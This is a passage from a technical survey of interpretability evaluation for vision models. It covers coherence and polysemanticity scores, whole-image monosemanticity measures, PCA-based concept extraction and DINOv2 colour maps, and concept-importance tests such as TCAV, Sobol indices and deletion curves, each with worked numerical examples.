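FaCT's shared dictionaries also contain concepts that are active in only one or two classes. One concept responds to the heads of foxes, while another responds to fur on many kinds of animal. All of these concepts are compared with the global baseline of 0.0005, so a concept that was active only for St Bernards would score about 0.40, slightly more than FaCT's average, even if its map in every image were random.

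Some of the increase from 0.09 to 0.37 may thus come from concepts that respond to fewer classes, rather than from more uniform regions. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because FaCT's "helmet" and "muzzle" concepts are shared between classes and still score highly. A baseline of random regions from the images that activate each concept would separate the two effects.

### Semantic coherence and visual polysemanticity

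CBM-Bench, the suite of tests by Alshami and colleagues, includes a similar score called semantic coherence. It also describes each region by averaging DINOv2 features under the attribution map, but it enlarges the features with a newer network called AnyUp. The score is the average of the cosines between all pairs of images, without activation weights or a random baseline. The three images in the example would score (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63.

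For supervised concept bottleneck models, the images used are those that contain the labelled concept. The six models in the benchmark scored 46–52% on CUB, 42–45% on PartImageNet, and 34–40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues consider these scores compatible with the models' poor results in the Energy Pointing Game, because a map that always covers the whole animal can be coherent without marking the right part.

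An average can hide that a concept has two meanings. Suppose eight of a concept's 15 strongest images show wheels and seven show parrots. Any two wheel images have a cosine of 0.9, as do any two parrot images, but a wheel image and a parrot image have a cosine of 0.3. Of the 105 pairs, 49 are within a group and 56 are between groups, so the average is 0.58. A concept with one, somewhat varied meaning could get the same score if every pair had a cosine of 0.58.

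Alshami and colleagues designed the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS) to detect such groups. They take the 15 images with the highest activation for a concept and use k-means to divide their region descriptions into two clusters, then three, and so on up to six. For each division, they calculate the silhouette score, which compares a region's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

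silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all regions, is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 if there are no real groups. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best silhouette score reaches a threshold τ, and VPS(τ) is the fraction of a model's concepts that are polysemantic.

If we measure distance as one minus the cosine, the wheel-and-parrot concept has a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, so its silhouette is 0.86. For the concept whose pairs all have a cosine of 0.58, a and b are equal, so the silhouette is 0.

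VPS has the opposite weakness. If a concept's 15 images showed 15 unrelated things, all the distances would be about equal and the silhouette would again be near 0. VPS would count the concept as having a single meaning, even though it has none. A low VPS is therefore a good result only if coherence is reasonably high.

### Results for five models that discover their own concepts

Alshami and colleagues applied both scores to five bottleneck models that learn without concept labels. Three use sparse autoencoders: DN-CBM and MSAE decompose CLIP's representation of the whole image, while CFM decomposes local features. MSAE and CFM are also Matryoshka autoencoders, whose concepts form nested groups, with the smaller groups trained to reconstruct the activations on their own. SALF-CBM uses CLIP to learn its concepts, and D-CBM forms them by clustering image segments. The table gives the results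 for the 5,000 validation images of MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, using a VPS threshold of 0.10.

| Model | VPS (lower is better) | Semantic coherence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

The two Matryoshka models had the highest coherence, and CFM also had the lowest VPS. Results were similar on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where CFM and MSAE had the lowest VPS and MSAE had the highest average coherence. MSAE's concepts also varied the most, from completely incoherent to highly coherent. Coherence was lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB, which Alshami and colleagues link to the parts' smaller size.

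D-CBM shows why VPS and coherence should be read together. Its VPS is slightly better than MSAE's, but its coherence is close to that of DN-CBM, which has far more polysemantic concepts according to VPS. Either many of D-CBM's concepts are too diffuse to form clusters, or the 15 images that activate them most strongly are more alike than the rest.

The second explanation is plausible because the coherence score gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. For models without a sparse autoencoder, it includes every concept in every image. DN-CBM has a related problem. On the three datasets with part labels, only about 1,260 of its 6,144 concepts were ever active, but about 615 were active in each image. A typical active concept therefore responded to about half of the images, and no meaningful concept could look uniform over such a large share of a dataset. A typical active concept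 responded to between 6% and 9% of the images for MSAE and about 1.5% for CFM. Frequent activation isn't the whole explanation, because MSAE's concepts are active more often than CFM's but are still more coherent.

The VPS threshold also affects the results. At higher thresholds, all five models appear largely free of polysemantic concepts, partly because the fraction of concepts above a threshold can only fall as the threshold rises. At a threshold as low as 0.10, some concepts may exceed it by chance, since each concept's score is the best result from up to five clusterings. The differences between models are more informative than any single percentage.

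Alshami and colleagues developed VPS after an existing measure, the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score, gave results they doubted. That score is the entropy of a vision-language model's short descriptions of each of the 15 regions. It ranked CFM and MSAE among the most polysemantic models, the reverse of their VPS ranking. Alshami and colleagues blame the reliance on language, which can give visually different things the same name, and the need to cut out each region with a hard threshold. They also preferred VPS because its results agreed with earlier studies of these models and, in their own user study, correlated more strongly with human judgments.

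### Scores that compare whole images

Other scores do without attribution maps and compare complete images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score to evaluate units of CLIP and the concepts that sparse autoencoders find in it. The judging network is usually DINOv2, with a smaller CLIP model as the alternative. It computes one vector for each image. For each unit, the researchers scale the activations to run from 0 to 1, multiply the two activations in every pair of images, and use these products as weights in an average of the cosines. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores of up to 1.00 are only possible if the calculation divides by the total weight.)

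With DINOv2's features, the average score was 0.0135 for CLIP's own units and 0.23 for a Matryoshka autoencoder with four times as many concepts as the last layer has units. With CLIP's features, the averages were 0.48 and 0.62. Raw scores computed with different networks therefore can't be compared. Even units that responded equally to everything would score well above zero with CLIP's features. The C²-score avoids this problem by subtracting a baseline.

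The scores for CLIP's own units hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 under DINOv2, probably because these units are active to some degree on almost every image. After scaling, nearly all image pairs contribute to the score, so it approaches the dataset's average similarity, whatever the unit's strongest images look like. A sparse concept avoids this effect because it is exactly zero on most images, so part of its advantage may come from how rarely it is active.

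Allowing fewer active concepts per image also raised the score but made the reconstruction less accurate. With one active concept, the average score was 0.37, but the autoencoder explained only 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations. With 50, the average fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%. A method could therefore score well with a dictionary that leaves out most of what the network computes.

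Omitting attribution maps makes the score simple to calculate but changes what counts as a good concept. A grass concept might be active for photographs of dogs, tents and football matches. Its C²-score could be high because the patches of grass look alike, while its whole-image score could be low because the photographs differ overall. A concept that responds to a different part of a St Bernard in each photograph would have the opposite result.

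### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces the Machine Interpretability Score, which automates a psychology experiment. In the original experiment, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The unit counts as interpretable if people usually choose correctly.

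Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines several pretrained networks and was adjusted to match human judgments. For each new image q, they calculate

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

The probability that the automated participant chooses correctly increases with the difference between Δ for the correct image and Δ for the other one. The score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of new images.

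For example, an image of a wheel might have an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples of a wheel unit and 0.2 to the weak ones, so Δ is 0.4. If the other image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.30, its Δ is −0.05, so the wheel is the clear choice.

The method still uses some human input. Zimmermann and colleagues set the relationship between similarity and probability using human answers for 5% of the units in an existing dataset. That dataset, from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), has more than 130,000 human responses. For individual units, the automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.80.

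The earlier experiments with people had covered 767 units from nine models and cost at least $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 models. They found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite trend for part-prototype networks, but those, unlike single units, are designed to compare parts.

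The Machine Interpretability Score measures how predictable a unit is, so a unit with more than one meaning can still score highly. If half of a unit's strong examples are wheels and half are parrots, a new picture of a wheel may have a similarity of 0.8 to the wheels and 0.2 to the parrots, an average of 0.5. This is well above a similarity of 0.2 to the weak examples, so the automated participant would choose correctly. VPS would probably identify this unit as polysemantic.

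### Duplicate concepts

All of these scores evaluate one concept at a time, so a dictionary can score well by repeating one good concept. A hundred copies of an excellent wheel concept, for example, would have an excellent average. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) measured how distinct the prototypes of several networks were and found such repetition in the original ProtoPNet, which often compared images using mostly the same part of the object.

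A separate measure has to detect such repetition. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes redundancy among the four measures it derives from a concept's example images. The others are clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between concepts.

CBM-Bench compares the concept vectors directly. Its dictionary disentanglement score is 1 minus a vector's average cosine similarity with all the others, counting negative values as zero. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM all scored highly, but averaging makes the score insensitive to duplicates. In a dictionary of 6,144 otherwise unrelated concepts, having an exact copy would lower a concept's score by less than 0.0002.

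Checking individual pairs is more revealing. The MonoSemanticity study listed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of about 12,300 autoencoder concepts. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million possible pairs of concepts shared any of these images, and the shared images made up more than half of the two lists combined in just 20 pairs.

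## Principal component analysis as a way to find and show concepts

Researchers in this field use principal component analysis (PCA) to extract concepts from a classifier and to visualise a pretrained network's features. To extract concepts, they run PCA on the classifier's activations, treat each resulting direction as a concept, and score these concepts like those of any other method. To visualise features, they run PCA on the features that DINOv2 computes for each image patch and display three of the components as red, green and blue, so patches with similar features tend to have similar colours.

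The coloured picture describes DINOv2 and contains no information about any classifier. It would look the same whether a classifier recognised St Bernards by their heads or by the lawn behind them.

### The computation

PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each one. The results form a matrix X with one row per vector.
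2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n, where n is the number of vectors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the unit vectors v that satisfy Cv = λv. These are the components. They are at right angles to one another, and λ is the variance along v. Sort them from the largest λ to the smallest.
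4. Project each activation a onto the components. Its score on v is (a − average) · v.

Suppose a layer has only two features. The first measures how much lawn a photograph shows, and the second how clearly it shows a St Bernard's face. Four photographs have the activations (8, 5), (8, 3), (2, 5) and (2, 3). Their average is (5, 4), so centring gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The features have variances of 9 and 1 and are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the two features. The lawn component accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance.

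In a real layer, each principal component usually mixes hundreds of features, and a few components often account for most of the variance. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), a study of self-driving systems built on pretrained image features, reports that about 14 components accounted for 90% of the variance among the 128 patches with the largest feature vectors.

The sign of a component is arbitrary. If v satisfies the equation in step 3, so does −v, and the software may return either.

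### Coloured part maps from DINOv2

Oquab and colleagues used two rounds of PCA to make their coloured maps. The largest version of DINOv2 represents each patch as a vector of 1,536 numbers. In the first round, the researchers ran PCA on these vectors, kept the patches with positive scores on the first component and discarded the others as background. In the second round, they pooled the remaining patches from three images of the same category, ran PCA again and gave each of the first three components its own colour.

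The first round removes the background if the difference between object and surroundings is the largest source of variation. Oquab and colleagues found that this round traced the outline of the main object very well, although nobody had trained DINOv2 to do this. In the second round, that difference is mostly gone, so the largest remaining variation is often between parts of the object.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the positive side of the first component can be the background. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) chooses the right side using the network's attention mask, which indicates where the last layer draws its information from. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) sets the threshold between object and background at the median score instead of zero, so it marks about half of all patches as object, however large the objects are. Centred scores average zero, so a threshold of zero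 also always leaves some patches on each side, and even a photograph of nothing but lawn would get a "foreground".

*SINDER* (2024) turns scores into colours by rescaling each component to the range 0 to 255 and using the three values as red, green and blue. A patch with the highest score on the first component and the lowest on the other two is pure red.

### What matching colours show

If the heads of three dogs are all green, their features have similar scores on the three components that vary most across those images. This is evidence that DINOv2 represents something like "head" without training on part labels. The match is more convincing when the animals differ in pose or when one image is a drawing, as in some of Oquab and colleagues' examples. But the examples were selected, and the maps do not measure how often such matches fail.

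The colour map shows only three of the 1,536 components. If those three hold 40% of the variance, two patches of the same colour can still differ along the directions that hold the other 60%. Matching colours therefore don't show that DINOv2 represents two regions in the same way. The C²-score and similar measures use all the dimensions, so they can give a low similarity to regions that look identical on the map.

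Colour contrast can also be misleading, because stretching each component to the full colour range gives a component with a variance of 1 as much contrast as one with a variance of 9. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues criticise part labels as too coarse. A sharp boundary on a dog's face might suggest that this is true of the label "head", but the underlying difference in features could be small.

The colours also depend on which images the researchers analysed together. In a set of three dogs, the largest variation might be between heads and bodies. If three aeroplanes were added, the first component could instead separate animals from machines, and the dogs' heads and bodies might then have almost the same colour, even though their features had not changed. *DINO-Tok* (2025) shows this sensitivity in real images. Feature 755 contributed most to the leading component for almost every ImageNet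 photograph of a ruler. In another image, cropping to the region around an eye changed the top feature from 755 to 616, and cropping to a finger changed it to 219.

Maps from separate analyses can't be compared by colour, because green may represent a different direction in each. To compare several versions of an image, *vividRGB* (2026) computes one average and one set of components from a balanced sample of all the versions and applies them to every version. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) compares networks by reordering each network's components and flipping their signs to match those of a reference network as closely as possible.

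A single analysis with three components can produce 48 maps with the same information, because there are eight combinations of signs and six ways to assign the components to colours. *DINOv3* (2025) tried all 48 and published the "visually most compelling one". This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that readers should not treat the map's visual appeal as a measurement.

Some of the colour may reflect where a patch is in the image rather than what it shows. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) predicted a patch's position from its DINOv2 features with an R² of 0.8 or higher. They used 100 microscope images of uniform materials, which have no natural top, bottom or central object. A few features rose steadily across the image whatever it contained. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026)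 averaged DINOv2's activations at each position over many images, which removes most of the content of any single image. A PCA of these averages still resembled the image grid.

Since heads are usually above bodies, a colour that seems to mark heads could partly mark the top of the picture. Position probably explains only a little of the agreement between DINOv2's maps of different images. *INSID3* (2026) reports that removing positional information improved DINOv2's accuracy at matching points between images by at most 0.3 percentage points. The gains were much larger for DINOv3, so position is a bigger concern for its maps.

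### The case for PCA as an extraction method

PCA's main advantage for extracting concepts from a classifier is that no other set of m linear components can reconstruct the centred activations with a smaller total squared error, as the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees. K-means and NMF minimise the same error under stricter constraints, so they generally fit less closely with the same number of concepts. PCA is also practical because its first ten components stay the same when a researcher asks for twenty, while K-means and NMF may return a completely different set.

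Yeh and colleagues proved that PCA can also maximise a form of completeness, their measure of how much of a classifier's behaviour a set of concepts can reproduce. The usual score uses accuracy. The theorem instead uses the squared distance between the classifier's output and the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. Among all sets of m concept vectors, the first m components are the best by this measure if five conditions hold:

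- The rest of the network, g, preserves distances, so activations that are a certain distance apart produce outputs that are the same distance apart.
- The classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class for every image in the test.
- Each image has a single activation instead of a grid of them.
- A concept's strength is the inner product of the activation and the concept vector, without the threshold that Yeh and colleagues normally apply.
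- The function that turns strengths back into activations is linear.

PCA keeps the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Since g preserves distances, the resulting outputs are also as close as possible to the original outputs, which are the correct answers.

Yeh and colleagues warn that the conditions are very strict, and the first two are even stricter together. If every output is exactly right and g preserves distances, all images of a class must have the same activation, and any two classes must be equally far apart. If the classes are also equally common, all the components that separate them have the same variance, so PCA ranks them arbitrarily. Activations in the last layers of real classifiers cluster by class, as Fel and colleagues point out, but the clusters still have some spread. The theorem shows what reconstruction and completeness have in common, but not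 that PCA finds the concepts a trained classifier relies on.

Yeh and colleagues also tested PCA on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Each method had to find five concepts. Eight participants per method saw ten image patches for each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. They identified an average of 3.875 of the five relevant shapes from PCA's concepts, 3.75 from K-means's and 3.0 from ACE's. The difference between PCA and K-means is too small to matter with so few participants. One of PCA's concepts showed two shapes in all ten patches.

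Participants found all five shapes using Yeh and colleagues' own method, which trains concepts for completeness. Its concepts were also more complete than PCA's, both on the artificial images and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. This is expected of a method that optimises completeness directly, but it confirms that PCA's components are not the most complete concepts in practice.

### High variance without influence on the decision

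The two-feature layer shows what can go wrong. Suppose the classifier ignores the lawn and answers "St Bernard" whenever the second feature is above 4. It then classifies two of the four photographs as St Bernards and two as other dogs. Assume all four answers are correct.

| Component kept | Variance kept | Rebuilt activations | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 90% | (8, 4), (8, 4), (2, 4), (2, 4) | 50% | 0 |
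| Face | 10% | (5, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5), (5, 3) | 100% | 1 |

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance but has no effect on the decision. The example violates the theorem's first condition, because g does not preserve distances. The activations (8, 5) and (2, 5) are 6 apart but lead to the same answer, while (8, 5) and (8, 3) are 2 apart but lead to different answers.

The ranking also depends on the scale at which a network stores a feature. If the lawn feature's values were ten times smaller, their variance would be 0.09, and the face would become the first component. The classifier's answers would stay the same because it ignores the lawn. For a feature that the classifier does use, the next layer could compensate with weights ten times larger. PCA uses only the activations, not those weights, so researchers need separate importance scores to measure a concept's effect on the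 output.

The first principal component can lack the wanted information. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) provides an example, applying PCA to DINOv3's features for images of tropical cyclones. Across the whole dataset, the first component separated diffuse clouds from well-organised spirals, which roughly corresponds to weak and mature storms. Among intense storms (central pressure below 950 hectopascals), it no longer followed intensity. Images at both ends of the component had similar eyes and surrounding cloud walls despite large differences in pressure and wind speed. The component seemed to reflect visual details such as orientation and texture.

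PCA can also miss a concept because it is always present. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head that appears in every photograph of a dog class. If its strength is the same in every image, centring the data removes it completely, even if the classifier could not recognise the class without it. This is less of a problem when PCA is applied to images from many classes, because only some of them contain the head.

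Finally, a component can combine two concepts as opposites. In the toy photograph of a dog on a lawn, the fur concept was (2, 0, 1) and the grass concept (0, 1, 1). The activations were (6, 0, 3) for the dog's back, (0, 2, 2) for the lawn and (2, 1, 2) for the paws in the grass. PCA's first component is about (0.94, −0.30, 0.17) and accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The dog's back scores 3.5 on it, the paws −0.7 and the lawn −2.9. The component describes the three locations efficiently, but it replaces fur and grass with a single scale from one to the other, so "less grass" and "more fur" would mean the same thing in an explanation.

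### The 2023 comparison with K-means and NMF

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on three classifiers, using the layer just before the logits and ten ImageNet classes. The study did not measure sparse autoencoders, so its ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the drawbacks that come with PCA's close fit. The table has the results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Strengths equal to zero | Instability | Distribution distance | Out-of-distribution score |
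|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Lower values are better in every column except the share of zeros, which measures sparsity. Fel and colleagues describe sparsity as the share of non-zero strengths, but K-means uses one concept per activation, so its 95% must be the share of zeros in a dictionary of about 20 concepts. PCA's 0% means every activation uses every component, so a complete explanation of one image would have to include them all.

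To measure instability, the researchers extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar concept vectors and compared their directions. PCA was the least stable method on all three classifiers, with instability scores between 0.38 and 0.43, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.04 to 0.08 for K-means. One likely reason is that some components have almost the same variance. If two variances were exactly equal, any rotation of the two components would fit the data equally well, so when they are nearly equal, small differences between samples of images can determine which directions PCA returns.

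In the last two columns, the distribution distance compares the full set of rebuilt activations with the full set of originals, while the out-of-distribution score measures how far each rebuilt activation is from its nearest real neighbours. PCA can produce negative numbers in a layer where real activations are never negative, which Fel and colleagues suggest as a reason for its poor out-of-distribution scores. Its disadvantage on this score was larger on EfficientNetV2 (2.44, against 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for K-means) but negligible on MobileNetV2 (0.16, against 0.15 for both). PCA led on distribution distance only for ResNet-50. It tied with NMF on MobileNetV2 and came last on EfficientNetV2.

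Unrealistic activations, which no photograph would produce, are a problem for any later test that feeds them to the rest of the classifier. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing concept or the unrealistic activation itself.

### Rediscovering ADE20K classes from DINOv3 features

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether unsupervised methods find concepts that people have already named. They fitted each method, without labels, to DINOv3's patch features for ImageNet photographs. They then tested the concepts on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which annotators have outlined objects and regions such as "person", "toilet" and "sky". For each of its 151 classes, they looked for the single concept whose activation best predicted which patches belonged to the class.

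The table includes two sparse autoencoders and semi-NMF, a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the concept vectors. The second autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder limited to 64 active concepts per patch. Mean average precision works as in the retrieval benchmark for DisParQ, but with patches instead of labelled regions. Purity is the share of a concept's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. A class counts as covered if its best concept has an average precision of at least 0.3.

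| Method | Active concepts per patch | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Standard autoencoder | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

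PCA covered about 12 classes, the standard autoencoder 40 and the Matryoshka autoencoder 87. PCA's best component for "person" did not activate consistently over the whole body, and its best one for "toilet" had no obvious meaning. Both autoencoders had lower reconstruction errors than PCA. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which covers a fixed set of m directions, because an autoencoder can choose a different set of concepts for every patch from a much larger dictionary.

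The comparison is also uneven because the dictionaries differ in size. PCA had 256 candidates for each class and could have had at most 1,024, the number of feature dimensions, while the autoencoders had 16,384. But K-means also had 16,384 candidates and covered only about four classes, so size alone can't explain the autoencoders' success. The K-means clusters had the highest purity in the table but the lowest mean average precision, which suggests that each one captured a small piece of a class.

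The test also requires one concept to identify a class by itself. PCA's 256 components together may contain enough information to recognise a person, even if no single component does. Rotating the components within the space they span would leave the reconstruction error unchanged but could change every other score in the table. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours methods whose individual concepts are meaningful, but consider this appropriate because a person browsing a dictionary has to understand its concepts one at a time. The low scores are therefore evidence that PCA makes a poor dictionary, but not that its components lack the information needed to recognise a person.

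Reconstruction error predicted class coverage poorly. Another Matryoshka autoencoder, with an average of only 6.5 active concepts per patch, had the highest error of all the methods, 0.591, yet covered 40.5% of the classes. PCA had about half that error but covered a fifth as many classes.

Sparse autoencoders have weaknesses too. Mencattini and colleagues found that some of the learned concepts leave holes in the objects they should cover. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can also learn different concepts each time they are trained on the same data, whereas PCA always returns the same components, apart from their signs. To make a dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 concepts more reproducible, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, required every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations.

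## Testing usefulness by removing concepts from the classifier

Part labels, DINOv2 features and principal components describe a concept without running the part of the classifier that turns activations into logits, so they can't show whether the classifier uses the concept. To test this, researchers remove or weaken the concept and see whether the output changes.

A concept's usefulness to a decision depends on the classifier, so it can be tested by removing the concept and measuring how the output changes. If removing fur lowers the logit for "St Bernard" and removing grass leaves it unchanged, the classifier used fur and not grass for that image, regardless of how well either concept matches an annotated part. The test needs no part labels and applies as easily to textures and backgrounds as to parts.

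In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) examined a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. An annotator would have correctly labelled the trousers as part of a spacesuit, but that label wouldn't explain the mistake.

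### Measuring the importance of one concept

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the first measure of concept importance, uses a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the logit rises as the concept's strength increases slightly:

derivative for concept i = ∂g(uVᵀ) / ∂uᵢ

Here u holds the strength of every concept in one activation. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images in which the derivative is positive. However, removing a concept is a large change, and a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny one. In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues add that neural network gradients are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output.

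They instead use Sobol indices, which come from the field of sensitivity analysis. They multiply each concept's strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, run g on it and repeat this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i varies. The index thus includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others.

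The simplest measure is occlusion, which sets one concept's strength to zero and measures how far the logit falls. If the rest of the network is a single linear layer, this fall equals the concept's strength times the derivative of the logit with respect to that strength, which is the concept's contribution to the logit. In the following example, four concepts contribute 4, 3, 1 and −1 to the logit for "school bus", for a total of 7.

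| Concept | Strength | Derivative | Contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Yellow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Windows | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Trees | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.04 |

The derivative ranks wheels third because it ignores how strongly they are present. In a linear layer, a concept's Sobol index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, which is 16/27 for wheels. Squaring removes the sign, so windows and trees have the same index even though windows count towards "school bus" and trees count against it.

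### Deletion curves, insertion curves and μFidelity

Researchers compare importance measures by removing concepts in the order each measure ranks them. For a deletion curve, they set the most important concept to zero, then the next, and plot the output after each step. If the order is right, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small.

Removing the four concepts in order of contribution gives logits of 7, 3, 0, −1 and 0. The logit rises at the end because trees counted against the class. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 5.5. Removing the concepts in the order based on derivatives (yellow, windows, wheels, trees) gives 7, 4, 3, −1 and 0, with an area of 9.5.

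An insertion curve plots the logit as concepts are restored from zero, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Restoring them in order of contribution gives logits of 0, 4, 7, 8 and 7 and an area of 22.5, compared with 18.5 for the order based on derivatives.

μFidelity tests the importance scores themselves as well as their order. Researchers remove many random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and calculate the correlation between two quantities: the total importance of the concepts in each set, and the fall in the output when that set is missing. In the example, contributions have a correlation of 1 because the logit falls by exactly their sum. Derivatives have a correlation of 0.64.

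In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues calculated deletion and insertion curves on more than 100,000 images. Sobol indices gave steeper curves than TCAV scores for concepts from NMF, PCA and two other decompositions.

These tests share the weakness that setting concepts to zero can produce unrealistic activations. Every insertion curve starts from one, because all its concepts have been removed. In a linear layer, a concept adds the same amount to the output whatever the other concepts are, so the tests still measure its contribution correctly. In earlier layers, the unrealistic activation may itself lower the output. The out-of-distribution scores in the comparison of PCA, K-means and NMF don't show whether this happens, because Fel and colleagues calculated them with all the concepts present.

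### The optimality theorem and its limits

Fel and colleagues proved that several importance measures are optimal when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. For a given dictionary, no other ranking can achieve a better deletion or insertion score, and μFidelity reaches its maximum of 1. The theorem covers four measures:

- Occlusion removes one concept at a time.
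- Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the concept's strength.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a path from zero to the actual strengths, then multiplies it by the strength.
- RISE averages the output over many random masks that leave the concept in place.

The proof relies on the logit being a weighted sum of the activations, uVᵀW + b, where W holds the class's weights and b is a constant. Each of the four measures then reduces to the contribution uᵢVᵢᵀW, apart from a positive factor and a constant that is the same for every concept. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, therefore gives the lowest possible logit after each removal.

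TCAV's derivative is missing from the list because in this layer it is the same for every image, whatever the concept's strength. VarGrad fails because it uses the variance of the derivative under random noise, and a constant derivative gives every concept a score of zero.

In earlier layers, the effect of one concept can depend on the others, and the proof no longer works. Suppose the layers after a middle layer compute

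logit = 5 × max(head, fur) + collar

and all three concepts have a strength of 1, for a logit of 6. Removing the head or the fur alone changes nothing, because the other one is enough. Occlusion gives both a score of 0 and ranks the collar first. Deleting in that order gives 6, 5, 5 and 0, with an area of 13. Removing the head and fur first gives 6, 6, 1 and 0, with an area of only 10. The best single concept to remove is not part of the best pair, so choosing the best one at each step no longer gives the best curve.

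The example also shows how correlated concepts can substitute for each other. Photographs of dogs usually contain both a head and fur, and a classifier could learn to recognize a dog from either. Removing them one at a time would make both look useless. Sobol indices handle this case better, because the head affects the output whenever the random numbers have weakened the fur. The indices are about 0.57 each for the head and the fur and 0.06 for the collar, which gives the better order.

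The dictionary can also split one concept into several that share its role in the last layer. Dividing the school bus's wheel concept into two identical copies leaves the logit at 7, but each copy contributes only 2, so yellow becomes the most important concept even though the classifier has not changed. A low score for one concept is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores what the concept shows, particularly when the dictionary is large.

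Fel and colleagues tested eight importance measures on four blocks of a ResNet-50. On average, deletion, insertion and μFidelity scores all improved in blocks closer to the output, so they recommend using the penultimate layer. This makes the ranking reliable but leaves out the simpler concepts of earlier layers, such as colours and curves.

### Completeness and the missing part of the activation

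A deletion curve starts from the rebuilt activation, uVᵀ, rather than the original one. If the original logit was 9 and the rebuilt one is 7, the dictionary has left out whatever produced the other 2, and even a perfect deletion curve would not show that gap.

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues can detect this problem because it uses the original classifier's accuracy as its reference. But it measures whether the concepts contain enough information, not whether the classifier uses them in that form. The small network that rebuilds the activations can combine the concept strengths in any way that helps. If researchers left out the usual threshold on the strengths, that network could recover every activation exactly from 512 independent directions in a layer of 512 numbers, even if the directions were random. A high score is therefore impressive only for a small set of concepts.

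Yeh and colleagues also divide completeness among individual concepts with ConceptSHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A concept's value is the average gain in completeness from adding it to sets of the other concepts, with every set size counting equally. Suppose two duplicate concepts each give a completeness of 0.8 alone, and also 0.8 together. Removing either one leaves completeness unchanged, but ConceptSHAP gives each a value of 0.4. The method therefore gives credit to concepts that can replace each other, but the number of sets to test doubles with every extra concept.

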